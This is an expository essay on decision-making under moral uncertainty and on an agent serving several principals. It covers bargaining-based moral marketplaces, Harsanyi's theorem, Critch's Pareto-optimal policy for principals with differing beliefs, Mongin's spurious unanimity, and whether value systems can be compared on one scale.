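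The aim is to justify dividing resources among theories in proportion to credence, which Kaczmarek and colleagues call *Proportionality*. Their main example is Torn Up, the case of Jane's choice between deworming pills and soup kitchens. Suppose that, per dollar, deworming is five times as choiceworthy as soup kitchens on the theory in which she has 0.6 credence, and that the ratio is reversed on the other theory. If she spends *d* per cent of her money on deworming, her donations score:

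- 5*d* + (100 − *d*) = 100 + 4*d* on the first theory
- *d* + 5 × (100 − *d*) = 500 − 4*d* on the second theory
- 0.6 × (100 + 4*d*) + 0.4 × (500 − 4*d*) = 260 + 0.8*d* in expectation, if the units are comparable

The expected score rises with every extra dollar for deworming, so under MEC Jane should give all her money to it, for a total of 340. A 60:40 split scores 308. In the marketplace, each representative wants to fund her own charity and neither has anything to offer the other, so they sign no contract and Jane should split her money 60:40.

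The theory assigns shares in proportion to begin with, so the result is not independent evidence for Proportionality. Support for Proportionality has to come from intuitions about cases like Torn Up, and Lloyd discusses a reason to distrust them. Many investors divide their savings evenly among whatever funds a provider offers, so they put four fifths into bonds if offered four bond funds and one stock fund, and four fifths into stocks if offered four stock funds and one bond fund. Splitting a donation may reflect the same habit. Lloyd reports that his intuition about donations survives reflection much better than any similar intuition about investments, but he is describing only his own intuitions.

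He also gives a reason to treat moral doubt differently from a bet. A gambler who can bet on many rolls of a die will almost certainly do best in the long run by maximising expected value, because good and bad luck even out. But if the theory that favours deworming is false, it is false every year that Jane donates, so her luck does not even out. However, the same is true of many factual doubts, such as whether deworming pills work.

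The marketplace differs from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's approach even in simple cases of giving. Their formula also recommends 60:40 in Torn Up when each theory's score is proportional to the amount its charity receives. Lloyd supposes instead that the theory with 0.6 credence, which favours global health, is averse to risk, so its score is the square root of the share of the money that goes to global health. Its representative would accept 36 per cent of the money for certain in place of a 60 per cent chance of all of it, since the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. The agreement then gives global health only about half the money if bargaining starts from the random dictator point, and about 43 per cent if it starts from the anti-utopia point.

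Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less money because it is averse to risk. A defender of this result could answer that the theory gets 71 per cent of its best possible score from half the money, so it has less to lose from a smaller share. This answer is good if the square root reflects how much good the money does but weak if it reflects only a dislike of gambles, and we cannot tell which from scores based on gambles. The marketplace avoids the problem because what a representative owns does not depend on her attitude to risk.

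### When the representatives make a deal

Proportionality alone would sometimes waste an agent's money. In a case called Procreation, Jane has equal credence in two opposed theories. Total utilitarianism favours a fertility programme that would add happy people to the world, while anti-natalism, on which it is gravely wrong to create people, favours a contraception programme. Both theories also support malaria nets, but less strongly. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the proportions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the scores are:

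- 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* on total utilitarianism
- −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m* on anti-natalism

If the representatives spend their halves separately, the utilitarian funds fertility and the anti-natalist funds contraception. The two programmes cancel out, and both theories score 0. If both representatives fund nets, each theory scores 3, but neither would do this without a contract. Whatever the anti-natalist does, the utilitarian adds 5 to her theory's score by funding fertility and only 1.5 by funding nets. The anti-natalist has the same reason to fund contraception.

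The product of the two scores simplifies to 9*m*² − 100(*f* − *c*)², which is highest when all the money goes to nets. The representatives therefore sign a contract to fund only nets, and Jane should do the same. If the scores share a unit, MEC also selects nets, with an expected score of 3 against 0 for either programme. But if anti-natalism's scores are multiplied by ten, MEC switches to contraception, which now scores 45 against 16.5 for nets. The contract stays the same, which limits how far a theory can dominate the decision by assigning enormous stakes.

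Kaczmarek and colleagues use the symmetric Nash solution here, so credences determine what each representative owns but do not appear as exponents. They consider this difference from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version unimportant for their purposes. However, the symmetric solution brings back the problem of counting theories. Suppose that Jane divides total utilitarianism into ten identical copies with 5 per cent credence each. Spending separately still leads to 0 on every theory, but the product now contains the utilitarian gain ten times and is highest when about 17 per cent of the money goes to the fertility programme, although only the number of listed theories has changed. Using credences as exponents would restore the original contract.

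Another difficulty arises when one representative does not care what happens to her share. George has saved a few thousand dollars for a car, but the money would save a child's life if he donated it. He is confident in a common-sense theory that permits either choice, but he has some credence in Peter Singer's view that he must donate. The common-sense representative is indifferent between donating her share and keeping it. Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that George may then do either with that share. So if he has 10 per cent credence in Singer's view, he must donate a tenth of the money and may keep the rest.

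They present this as a way to stop moral doubt from making life too demanding. But giving everything is better on one of George's theories and worse on neither, just as risotto was for the diner who might have ordered foie gras. A rule that respects unanimity would therefore require him to give everything. Nash's formula can't choose between his options, because the common-sense theory's gain is 0 whatever he does, which makes the product 0 too.

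### Property rights and trade

Lloyd developed the *property rights theory*, which closely resembles the marketplace, in a 2022 working paper. It also gives each theory a share of the agent's resources and lets the representatives trade. Lloyd compares moral doubt to scarcity. Someone with unlimited money could fund every charity her moral theories recommend, and a surgeon with unlimited organs would never have to ask whether she may kill one patient to save five. Societies often respond to scarcity by assigning property and letting people trade it, and he thinks a morally uncertain person can do something similar in her own deliberation.

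The resources can include time as well as money. In one example, Kathleen is choosing a career and deciding where to donate. One of her theories implies that the world most needs people like her to do climate research, and another that it most needs donations to global health. The first theory's representative can use its share of the money to buy some of the second representative's share of Kathleen's working hours. Kathleen then spends part of her career on climate research and the rest in a well-paid job, and gives all her donations to global health. Lloyd acknowledges that two careers are less efficient than one, so the representatives might prefer a deal in which Kathleen has only one.

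The main formal difference lies in how the representatives choose among possible deals. Nash's formula requires every theory to rank gambles by their expected scores. Some theories give extra weight to the worst possible result, and others only rank options, so the formula does not apply to them. Lloyd uses a rule called *Position Maximin*, which needs only rankings:

1. List the deals that are Pareto optimal and that no representative thinks worse than having no deal.
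2. For each representative and each deal, find the fraction of the listed deals that she considers no better than it.
3. Choose the deal whose lowest fraction is highest.

Suppose three representatives rank three possible deals as X, Y, Z; as Z, Y, X; and as Y, X, Z. The fractions for Y are two thirds, two thirds and 1, so its lowest is two thirds. X and Z are each some representative's last choice, so the lowest fraction for each is one third. The representatives therefore choose Y.

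This makes the theory more widely applicable, but the result depends on how one lists the deals. If we add a near-copy of X that the second representative likes slightly more than X and the others slightly less, the list has four deals, and Y and the copy tie with a lowest fraction of one half. The Borda rule had a similar weakness. Lloyd assumes that money and time have a natural scale, such as hours rather than the square of hours, but separate options have no such scale. He adopts Position Maximin only tentatively.

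Lloyd also uses the theory to explain why moral knowledge is worth paying for. In one example, an agent with equal credence in two theories can score 900 on both by compromising. If she pays an oracle to tell her which theory is true, she can score 1,000 on that theory, minus the fee. Each representative is certain that her own theory is true, so each expects the oracle to endorse it and is willing to pay up to 100. MEC gives the same maximum fee if the theories' units are comparable. However, the representatives' reason for paying is odd. They agree to pay only because each expects the oracle to endorse her own theory, while the agent already knows that one of them is mistaken.

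### Choices that cannot be divided

Many moral choices do not involve a budget that an agent can divide. For these cases, Lloyd and Kaczmarek et al. propose a lottery among the theories' representatives. The representative of a theory with 10 per cent credence has a 10 per cent chance of deciding what the agent does. Before the draw, the representatives can make contracts about what they will do if they win.

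The case that Kaczmarek and colleagues call Mining Safari, with giraffes and canaries in two flooding shafts, shows how a contract can remove the lottery. The rescuer gives equal credence to Singer's view that saving a canary is as good as saving a giraffe and Shelly Kagan's view that it is a quarter as good.

| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
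| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Without a contract, the winner of the draw saves her favourite animals. This amounts to a coin toss between the first two options, with an expected score of 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Leaving both shafts open scores 16 and 8, so both representatives agree to it whoever wins the draw, and the rescuer should do it.

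The scores of 16 and 8 for blocking neither shaft do not quite match the story, in which 6 giraffes and 12 canaries would then survive, giving scores of 18 and 9. The contract is the same either way. Under MEC, however, the rescuer should block neither shaft if the scores are 18 and 9, but should block the canaries' shaft if they are 16 and 8, because its expected score is then higher, at 12.5 to 12.

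Sometimes no contract is possible. In Trolley, a bystander to a runaway trolley has 10 per cent credence in a theory on which she should push a man, George, to save two strangers, and 90 per cent in one on which she must not. One theory's representative wants the push to be as likely as possible and the other wants it to be as unlikely as possible, so they have nothing to trade.

Kaczmarek and colleagues consider two ways to turn this into advice. The first is to hold the lottery, which gives a 10 per cent chance that the bystander should kill George. The result is especially hard to accept if the lottery selects killing, since the bystander would have to kill a man while 90 per cent confident that it was wrong. One of the three philosophers finds the lottery plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive.

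Lloyd partly defends the lottery for resources that come in indivisible units. He would hold a separate draw for each unit. If Jane had to give away 1,000 equal grants, she would award about 600 of them according to value system 1, and the split would rarely differ from 60:40 by more than a few percentage points. With a single indivisible choice, as in Trolley, there are no other draws to balance the result.

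In the second way, which follows Newberry and Ord's parliament, the representatives bargain as if the lottery were real, and the agent takes the most likely result. If the representatives agree on one option, as in Mining Safari, the agent takes it. In Trolley, not pushing George has a 90 per cent chance, so she does not push him. Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that the purpose of a theory of moral uncertainty is to recommend a definite course of action, which a lottery does not do. They leave open which of the two ways is better.

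Not pushing George seems right, but the second way always follows the more probable theory when there are only two options and the theories disagree. At 51 per cent to 49, the less probable theory would have no influence, even if the choice mattered far more by its standards than any other the agent would ever face. The rule also has the parliament's problem with split votes. C can win because the theories that rank it last favour slightly different versions of A.

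## One agent serving several principals

The grants officer's two clients are real, unlike the imaginary representatives that moral theories need. The clients may disagree about facts as well as values, and either can refuse to hire her. The best-known result about acting for a group assumes that its members agree about the facts. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) argued that someone who acts for such a group and respects its unanimous preferences must maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A person's *utility* for an option is a score based on how she ranks gambles.

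### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has four assumptions:

- Each principal ranks gambles by their expected utility.
- The agent also ranks gambles by expected utility.
- Everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes.
- The agent is indifferent between two gambles if all the principals are, and prefers one if at least one principal prefers it and none prefers the other.

It follows that the agent's score for any option *O* is

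U(*O*) = *w*₁ × U₁(*O*) + *w*₂ × U₂(*O*)

where U₁ and U₂ are the principals' utilities, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are fixed positive weights. Each further principal adds another term.

The first step of the proof uses unanimity. If two gambles give each client the same expected utility, neither client minds which one the officer takes, so the officer must be indifferent too. Her score for a gamble therefore depends only on her clients' scores. The second step uses the fact that she also ranks gambles by expected utility, so her score for a fair coin toss between two options is halfway between her scores for the options. Only a weighted sum of the clients' scores, plus a constant that doesn't affect her choices, has both features.

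In the three-option case, suppose the officer could also burn the money, which scores 0 for both clients. She scores burning at 0, A at 0.6 and C at 0.4. A fair toss between A and C is then worth 0.5 to her and to each client. A gamble with a five-in-seven chance of B and a two-in-seven chance of burning the money is also worth 0.5 to each client, because 5/7 × 0.7 = 0.5. The officer must therefore score this gamble at 0.5 too, which makes B worth 0.7 to her. She can't score B higher for being a compromise, or lower for being nobody's favourite.

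If the first client's weight is *w* and the second's is 1 − *w*, A scores *w*, B scores 0.7 and C scores 1 − *w*. The officer therefore chooses B whenever *w* is between 0.3 and 0.7, so a dispute between her clients over whether to split the influence 60:40 or 40:60 would not change her choice.

The Nash solution also selects B throughout this range, but the two rules differ outside it. If the first client's weight is 0.75, an officer who adds up weighted utilities chooses A, and the second client gets nothing. The Nash solution still makes B the most likely outcome.

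Adding up utilities can also seem unfair. Suppose B is unavailable and the clients have equal weights. A, C and a coin toss between them all score 0.5, so this method gives the officer no reason to toss the coin, even if both clients think each deserves a chance. Jane could make the same complaint on behalf of her moral theories, but it is stronger here because the officer has duties to both clients.

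### Who sets the weights, and on what scale

Weights of 0.99 and 0.01 and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 both meet Harsanyi's conditions, so the clients have to choose the weights some other way. They could find the Nash solution first and derive the weights from it, because any Pareto optimal agreement maximises some weighted sum if the officer can use lotteries.

A contract that specifies a 60:40 split between two clients but no common scale for their preferences also leaves open how much each client counts. Multiplying one theory's scores by ten changed Jane's choice under MEC for the same reason.

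*Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)* (Baccelli and Pivato, 2020) describes two further objections by the economist Amartya Sen, one of which is that Harsanyi's proof takes one set of preferences at a time, so the weights could change whenever the preferences do. The officer could give the first client a weight of 0.6 while she favours the pills, and cut it to 0.2 if she came to favour a charity that the officer dislikes. Mongin, a French economist and philosopher, later proved versions of the theorem in which the weights stay the same whatever the principals want.

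Sen also objects that utilities derived from gambles describe a person's attitude to risk, not necessarily her welfare. Mongin and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2016 that the weighted sum can still represent welfare when there is no risk.

### Principals with different beliefs

Harsanyi's result does not carry over to principals who disagree about the facts. Critch proved a replacement in 2017, which Desai, Critch and Russell developed further in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). In that paper, the principals choose the agent's policy by bargaining. Its examples range from a couple who share a household robot to two nations that deploy a powerful AI system together.

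In the cake example, the robot sees the cake through a sensor before deciding how to divide it. Alice thinks the cake has a 90 per cent chance of looking red to the robot and a 10 per cent chance of looking green. Bob thinks the reverse. Suppose they instruct the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Halving the cake would give each only 20.

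A robot that applied fixed weights after looking at the cake would never follow this instruction. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour, because halving it gives a weighted total of 20 and giving either person the whole cake gives less. Alice always gets the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds, and Bob always gets it if her weight is below one third.

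The solution is to fix the weights before the robot sees anything, and to apply them to what each principal expects by her or his own beliefs. Desai and colleagues prove that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if some pair of weights makes it the policy with the highest weighted total of these expectations. (Their standard is slightly weak. It rules out a policy only if another is better for both principals, so all the weight can go to one of them.)

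Each expectation is an average over what the robot might see. Alice's is 0.9 times her utility if the cake looks red, plus 0.1 times her utility if it looks green. For Bob, the probabilities are reversed. What the robot does with a red cake therefore counts nine times as much in Alice's expectation as in Bob's. If their initial weights are equal, then once the robot sees red, it should act as if Alice's weight were 0.9 and give her the whole cake.

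The same reasoning applies to a long series of observations and actions. At each step, the agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

*w*₁ × P₁(*h*) × E₁[U₁ | *h*, *a*] + *w*₂ × P₂(*h*) × E₂[U₂ | *h*, *a*]

where

- *h* is the history of what the agent has observed and done so far
- P₁(*h*) is the probability that the first principal assigned to those observations, given the agent's actions
- E₁[U₁ | *h*, *a*] is the utility that the first principal's beliefs lead her to expect if the agent now takes action *a* and follows the same rule afterwards.

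The terms for the second principal have the same meaning. The rule is a *backward recursion*. One works out the last step first, because the value of an action depends on what the agent will do later.

Suppose two principals start with equal weights. The first thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, the second thinks 20 per cent, and it rains.

| | First principal | Second principal |
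|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability assigned to rain | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weight × probability | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weight after, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

This is the arithmetic of Bayesian updating, with weights in place of probabilities. If each principal repeats their forecast for the next day and it stays dry, the weights return to 0.5 each. If the principals always agree on the probabilities, both weights shrink by the same factor, so their ratio never changes, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

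Suppose that the grants officer's clients have equal weights and these beliefs about rain, and that she can wait a day before she pays out. If it rains, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.7, so she chooses A. If it stays dry, the weights reverse and she chooses C. Each client expects to get their favourite option with a probability of 0.8, which is better than the 0.7 they would get from B. Both therefore prefer this policy, even though the weather doesn't affect either charity.

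Under this rule, the agent judges each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs. If the first client is certain that deworming pills work and the second is certain that they don't, the officer calculates the first client's benefit as though they work, whatever she believes herself. She gives the first client's interests less weight only if she observes something that the second client's beliefs predicted better, so the first client's mistakes about things the officer never observes don't reduce that client's influence.

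### The FrozenLake simulation

Desai and colleagues tested the rule in a modified version of FrozenLake, a simple simulation in which an agent crosses an icy grid to reach a goal. The first principal wanted the agent to reach a square labelled 1 and believed every move would work as intended. The second wanted it to reach a square labelled 2 and believed each move had a 20 per cent chance of taking the agent to the wrong neighbouring square because the ice was slippery.

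In a world without slipping, the agent first headed for the second principal's goal, then turned towards the first principal's goal after eight successful moves in a row. The first principal had been certain that all eight moves would succeed. The second had given each move an 80 per cent chance, which made the chance of eight successes 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. The first principal's weight had therefore grown about sixfold relative to the second's.

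In the slippery world, the agent's first move went wrong. The first principal had given this outcome zero probability, so her weight fell to zero and the agent went to the second principal's goal. Her weight could never recover, because multiplying zero by any later probability gives zero.

The researchers also examined how the losing principal would view the agent's progress, since a principal with poor prospects might try to end the arrangement. At each step, they ran 100 simulations of what would happen next if the loser's beliefs were true. In the world without slipping, the second principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. In the slippery world, the first principal could see after one move that the agent would never reach her goal.

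The simulation shows how the rule works but is too small to show how well it would work for real principals. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2018 and made its reviews public. One reviewer noted that the grid had very few states and that the agent always knew its position, although the theory also covers agents that don't. The same reviewer objected to the term "reinforcement learning" because the agent calculates its policy from models it already has instead of learning by trial and error. In 2020, Critch told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the paper had interested individual researchers but had not led to a flurry of further work.

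### Betting away one's influence

A principal whose predictions are consistently worse can lose almost all her influence. If the two principals in the rain example each repeated their forecast for ten days and it rained every day, the second principal's weight would fall to about one in a million. She could also lose much of her influence through bad luck, since it sometimes rains when the chance of rain really was 20 per cent.

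Critch does not recommend simply adopting the rule. He told Filan that the result was "not normative" and that the worst plausible consequence of the paper would be someone taking the formula and running it. He considers it unfair that people could enthusiastically agree to a policy that looked excellent by their own beliefs and then lose badly because those beliefs were wrong.

Filan pointed out that well-informed traders also profit at others' expense in the stock market, and that the market seems stable and does roughly what people want. Critch, who used to work in finance, replied that markets also concentrate resources among those who predict them best, and that many people object to this. The comparison also seems weaker than Filan suggests because an investor can buy an index fund if she doesn't trust her own judgment, or stop trading after a loss, while a principal who has agreed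 to the policy makes a new bet every time the agent observes something.

### Spurious unanimity

The bets also raise the question of whether an agent should give people what they all want when they want it for incompatible reasons. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) calls such agreement *spurious unanimity* and argues that it carries no moral weight.

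In Mongin's example, a poor country is considering a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and customs that their traditional way of life will disappear, and they welcome this. The others want to keep their traditions and expect only a little extra trade, which will make life more convenient. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks an international organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to fund it.

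He argues that whoever decides for the group needs reasons for ranking one option above another. A bare preference is not a reason, so the decision-maker has to look at why people prefer what they do. If people agree for conflicting reasons, the decision-maker cannot learn from their agreement which reasons to accept.

The cake bet shows why the objection is strong. If the true chance of red is *q*, Alice's expected utility is 30 × *q* and Bob's is 30 × (1 − *q*). These add up to 30, so at least one of them must be below the 20 that each would get from halving the cake. If the chance is between one third and two thirds, the bet is worse for both. Alice and Bob can both favour it only because they have different beliefs about the colour.

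A related theorem shows that an agent with a single set of beliefs cannot always respect this kind of agreement. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) considers people who each maximise expected utility using their own probabilities, and an agent who does the same while respecting their unanimous preferences. Under some technical conditions, an agent who only has to follow strict preferences that everyone shares must adopt one person's beliefs or one person's values completely. If she must also prefer an option whenever someone prefers it and nobody objects, she can't meet the conditions at all. Hylland and Zeckhauser published an earlier impossibility result for group decisions in 1979.

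In the rain bet, if the officer gives her clients equal weight, A and C are each worth 0.5 to her. The bet always leads to one of them, so it is worth 0.5 whatever she thinks about the weather. B is worth 0.7, so she prefers B, although both clients prefer the bet. She could prefer the bet too if she gave the first client a weight of 0.9 and adopted that client's belief about rain, which would make the bet worth 0.74, but then she would hardly be serving the second client.

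Critch's policy avoids the theorem because the agent's values change with what it observes. Before the weather is known, funding the pills contributes 0.4 to the officer's total if it rains and 0.1 if it stays dry. Economists call such values *state-dependent*. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin proves that the impossibility disappears if the agent's values can depend on the state of the world without restriction. However, the agent's choices then no longer reveal its probabilities, and he thinks this gives up much of the point of the Bayesian approach.

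State-dependent values are often reasonable. For example, money may be worth more to someone if she lives than if she dies. But rain does not make deworming pills more useful. The officer values them more on a wet day only because of the bet. The possibility result therefore explains how Critch's policy can exist but gives no independent reason to follow it.

According to Mongin, most writers who face this choice would keep expected utility for the agent and drop the requirement to respect every unanimous preference. Members of the *ex post* school, for instance, would combine people's values but let the agent form her own view of the facts. The officer would then choose B. This is sensible if she knows more about the weather than her clients do, but the school does not explain how she should choose her probabilities. Billot and Vergopoulos (2014) also point out that weakening the unanimity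 requirement may let a society act against what all its members want.

Mongin's charge is less convincing when he extends it to cases without factual disagreement. In a second version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other only the second, but both think the bridge is worthwhile overall. Mongin again denies that their agreement should settle the matter. By this standard, much ordinary compromise would be spurious. If the officer's clients both accept B, one for its health programme and the other for its meals, neither is mistaken about what she will get.

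### Sharing information before betting

A natural remedy is to respect unanimity only when people agree about both the probabilities and the values. Mongin shows that this avoids the impossibility theorem, but he finds a problem with it. Suppose 10 per cent of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Both then say that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each would say this only after drawing a white ball, so the total is two and they are both wrong.

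If two people have each drawn a ball and both expect the total number of white balls to be odd, an observer who hears them should conclude that it is even. Someone who has drawn a black ball thinks that the other person probably has too, which would make the total zero. Only someone who has drawn a white ball would expect an odd total, so both people must have drawn white balls, and the total is two. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) describes the same weakness under the name "complementary ignorance".

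If the two people told each other what they had said, each would work out what the other had drawn and change her mind. Principals should likewise find out why they disagree before they let an agent settle a bet between them. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2017 announcement of Critch's result, lists this among six open problems. A principal might give up some weight in return for another's evidence, but it is unclear how they should arrange the trade.

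Some disagreements might survive the exchange. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot continue to disagree once their current probabilities are common knowledge. Critch told Filan that this rarely applies to real people, because they start from different assumptions, partly for genetic and cultural reasons. He added that people in a lasting dispute seldom fully understand what they disagree about, and that further discussion usually uncovers a confusion or a difference in information. Principals therefore have a good reason not to bet early, since a misunderstanding could lead the policy to permanently reduce someone's influence.

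People with the same beliefs can still agree for conflicting reasons if those beliefs are imprecise. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) study people who have a range of probabilities and judge one option at least as good as another only if it is at least as good under every probability in that range. They consider the principle that if nobody judges X at least as good as Y, the group should not either.

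Suppose that both clients think the chance of rain is somewhere between 20 and 80 per cent. X funds the pills if it rains and the soup kitchens if it stays dry, and Y does the reverse. Neither client judges X at least as good as Y, because Y is better for the first, who wants the pills, if rain is unlikely, and better for the second if rain is likely. But an officer who gives the clients equal weight knows that X and Y have the same total value whatever the weather, so she judges them equally good, which violates the principle.

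Kurata and Nakamura trace their general result to this kind of spurious unanimity. In most cases, an agent who follows the principle has to adopt one person's values. This is a reason to reject the principle, which treats two people's failure to reach a judgment as agreement. The result does not affect Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes that everyone has the same precise probabilities. In *Robust Social Decisions* (2016), Danan, Gajdos and colleagues more cautiously require a group to respect only shared preferences that are robust to the imprecision in people's beliefs.

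### Whether the principals would agree to share

Critch defends the bets by arguing that principals may otherwise refuse to share an agent. As he explained to Filan, each party to a negotiation compares the proposed deal with what it could get by walking away. A deal that misses a Pareto improvement is more likely to fall short of someone's alternative. Suppose Alice and Bob could each expect a utility of 24 from buying a separate robot. Both would reject a shared robot that always halves the cake, which each values at 20, but accept one that settles their bet, which each values at 27.

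He is most concerned about countries or companies that might fight over powerful AI systems if they cannot share them. A policy that exploits the parties' mistaken beliefs may be better for everyone than a war. But people can also agree to terrible things because their beliefs conflict. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

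Critch's defence is compatible with Mongin's objection, because Critch is predicting which policies people will accept, while Mongin is asking whether their shared preference gives an outsider a reason to act on it. Mongin also distinguishes preferences from decisions, and he does not think spurious agreement undermines the idea that democratic decisions are legitimate because the people made them. Similarly, the officer may be bound by a contract that both clients signed with full information, even if she thinks their bet is foolish. Without such a contract, she should not make the bet for them merely because she has worked out that both would like it.

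Principals might also prefer a safer contract. Another NeurIPS reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, because they often seem to choose a fairer arrangement instead. The reviewer also thought many people would be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough for the rule to work. Critch also thinks fairness should limit the bets, but he does not know how to balance fairness against the need for agreement.

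The officer's clients could set a minimum for their weights in the contract. If each weight had to stay above 0.3, she would choose B whether or not it rained. By their own beliefs, each client would give up 0.1 in expected value, since B is worth 0.7 to them and the bet is worth 0.8. In return, neither would risk ending up with nothing.

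## Whether value systems can be measured on one scale

MEC and the weighted sum of the principals' utilities both require a common unit, and neither Jane's credences nor the clients' 60:40 split provides one. Some philosophers think no such unit exists.

### The sceptics' case

Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* quotes an early version of the objection, which James Hudson gave in 1989. In Hudson's example, an agent has 0.6 credence that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and 0.4 credence that self-realisation is. Hudson measures pleasure in "hedons" and self-realisation in "reals". One act produces 10 hedons and 2 reals, and another produces 9 hedons and 30 reals. The agent would lose 1 hedon and gain 28 reals by choosing the second act over the first.

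To weigh these, she would need to know how many reals are worth a hedon. But on each of her theories one of the two goods is worthless, so neither theory gives an exchange rate. Hudson concluded that she has no reasonable way to take her doubt into account. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* likens the task to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

The difficulty is just as clear in a choice between killing one person and letting several die. Suppose someone is evenly divided between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing the innocent, and a friend tells her to kill if that would save at least seven lives. It is hard to see what would make seven the right number rather than six or twelve. Edward Gracely, Brian Hedden, and Gustafsson and Torpman all rely heavily on this problem to argue against moral hedging.

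*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) separates two problems that the sceptics tend to treat as one. The *Reference Problem* is that different theories may be about different kinds of value, as in Hudson's case. The *Scale Problem* arises even when the theories are about the same kind of value. For example, a prioritarian who is unsure only how much extra weight the worse off should get has no Reference Problem. But each version of her view determines its scores except for the choice of unit, and her decision may depend on which units she picks.

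### Families of theories

Tarsney answers that some theories have enough content in common to supply the unit. His example is Clara, a consequentialist who is sure that pleasure is good in itself but unsure whether beauty is too. On her second theory, beauty has a rate of exchange with pleasure. Tarsney defines an "aestheton" as the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon on that theory. If Clara's credence in the pleasure-only theory is *p*, the expected value of an option is

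EV(*O*) = hedons(*O*) + (1 − *p*) × aesthetons(*O*)

Suppose Clara can fund a clinic that produces 10 hedons (units of pleasure) or a museum that produces 4 hedons and 20 aesthetons (units of beauty). Both theories she is considering value hedons equally, so the hedons count in full. Only one theory values beauty, and it values an aestheton as much as a hedon. If Clara has 0.4 credence in that theory, the museum is worth 4 + 0.4 × 20 = 12 and the clinic is worth 10, so she should fund the museum.

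The method can also work for Hudson's agent if she has some credence in a third theory on which pleasure and self-realisation both count. If a hedon is worth 5 reals on that theory, 28 reals are worth 5.6 hedons, and she should choose the second act. The same holds whenever a hedon is worth less than about 19 reals. However, Tarsney requires the exchange rate to be the same on every theory that values both goods. Someone who takes the third theory seriously will usually be unsure of the rate, and will then have credence in several versions of the theory, each with a different rate.

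Shared content can also be misleading. Clara might believe in the pleasure-only theory mainly because she thinks value is an objective feature of the world, and in the broader theory mainly because she thinks value depends on what people happen to care about. Pleasure is good on both theories, but "good" doesn't seem to mean the same thing in each. Tarsney accepts that his method fails in this case.

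The method does not depend on consequentialism. Tarsney describes David, who is certain that moral prohibitions are absolute and that a prohibition applies whenever the chance of violating it is above one half. David can stop Thomas from killing ten people only by killing Thomas. Thomas may be an innocent threat, and David is also unsure whether one may kill innocent threats. On Tarsney's proposal, David must not kill Thomas if it is more likely than not both that Thomas is innocent and that killing innocent threats is forbidden. If the probabilities are independent and equal 0.7 and 0.6, the chance that both claims are true is 0.42, so David may kill Thomas even though he thinks each claim is probable. David decides by comparing probabilities and does not need a unit of value.

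Sometimes the content of two theories only narrows the range of possible comparisons between them. Simone divides her credence equally between utilitarianism and a theory that gives people below some threshold of well-being twice the weight of people above it. The second theory might count the worse off for more than utilitarianism does, or the better off for less. If the theory explains the extra weight, for example by the unfairness of deprivation, the explanation may settle which of these is true. If it doesn't, Tarsney suggests that the weight of the worse off on the second theory is still between one and two times their weight on utilitarianism. A benefit to someone below the threshold is then worth between 1.33 and 1.5 times the same benefit to someone above it. Suppose Simone can give either 10 units to a poor person or some larger amount to a rich one. She should help the rich person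 if the larger amount is 20 and the poor person if it is 12. She lacks an answer only if it is between about 13.3 and 15.

Tarsney concedes that such families may turn out to be "few, small, and far between", but he thinks even a few are enough to defeat the sceptics' general argument, because people face values they cannot compare even when they have no doubt about moral theories. Someone may be unable to compare her duties to her country with those to a sick relative, yet nobody concludes that investors should therefore stop maximising expected returns. The argument succeeds against a blanket rejection of hedging, but it does not help someone torn between utilitarianism and Kant, who may have to fall back on following whichever family of theories she finds more plausible.

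### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that choiceworthiness is a single quantity, and that any two theories which measure it can be compared directly. MacAskill explained the idea in 2014 by analogy with electric charge. Physicists may choose any unit for charge, but one object has more charge than another because of the amounts they have, which don't depend on the unit.

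Under this account, Simone's question would have an answer even if nothing explained the extra weight. Suppose one theory doubles the weight of the worse off and another halves the weight of the better off. The two rank every option and every gamble identically, but on a universal scale they are different theories because all differences in value are twice as large on the first. Simone could divide her credence between them.

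The analogy with charge is weakest when it comes to measurement. Physicists can compare charges by measuring the forces between charged objects. But someone certain of the doubling theory would make the same choices as someone certain of the halving theory, and it is hard to see what evidence could favour either theory unless the reasons behind them differ. A universal scale would make Jane's question meaningful, but she would still need a way to answer it.

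### Comparisons that the agent constructs

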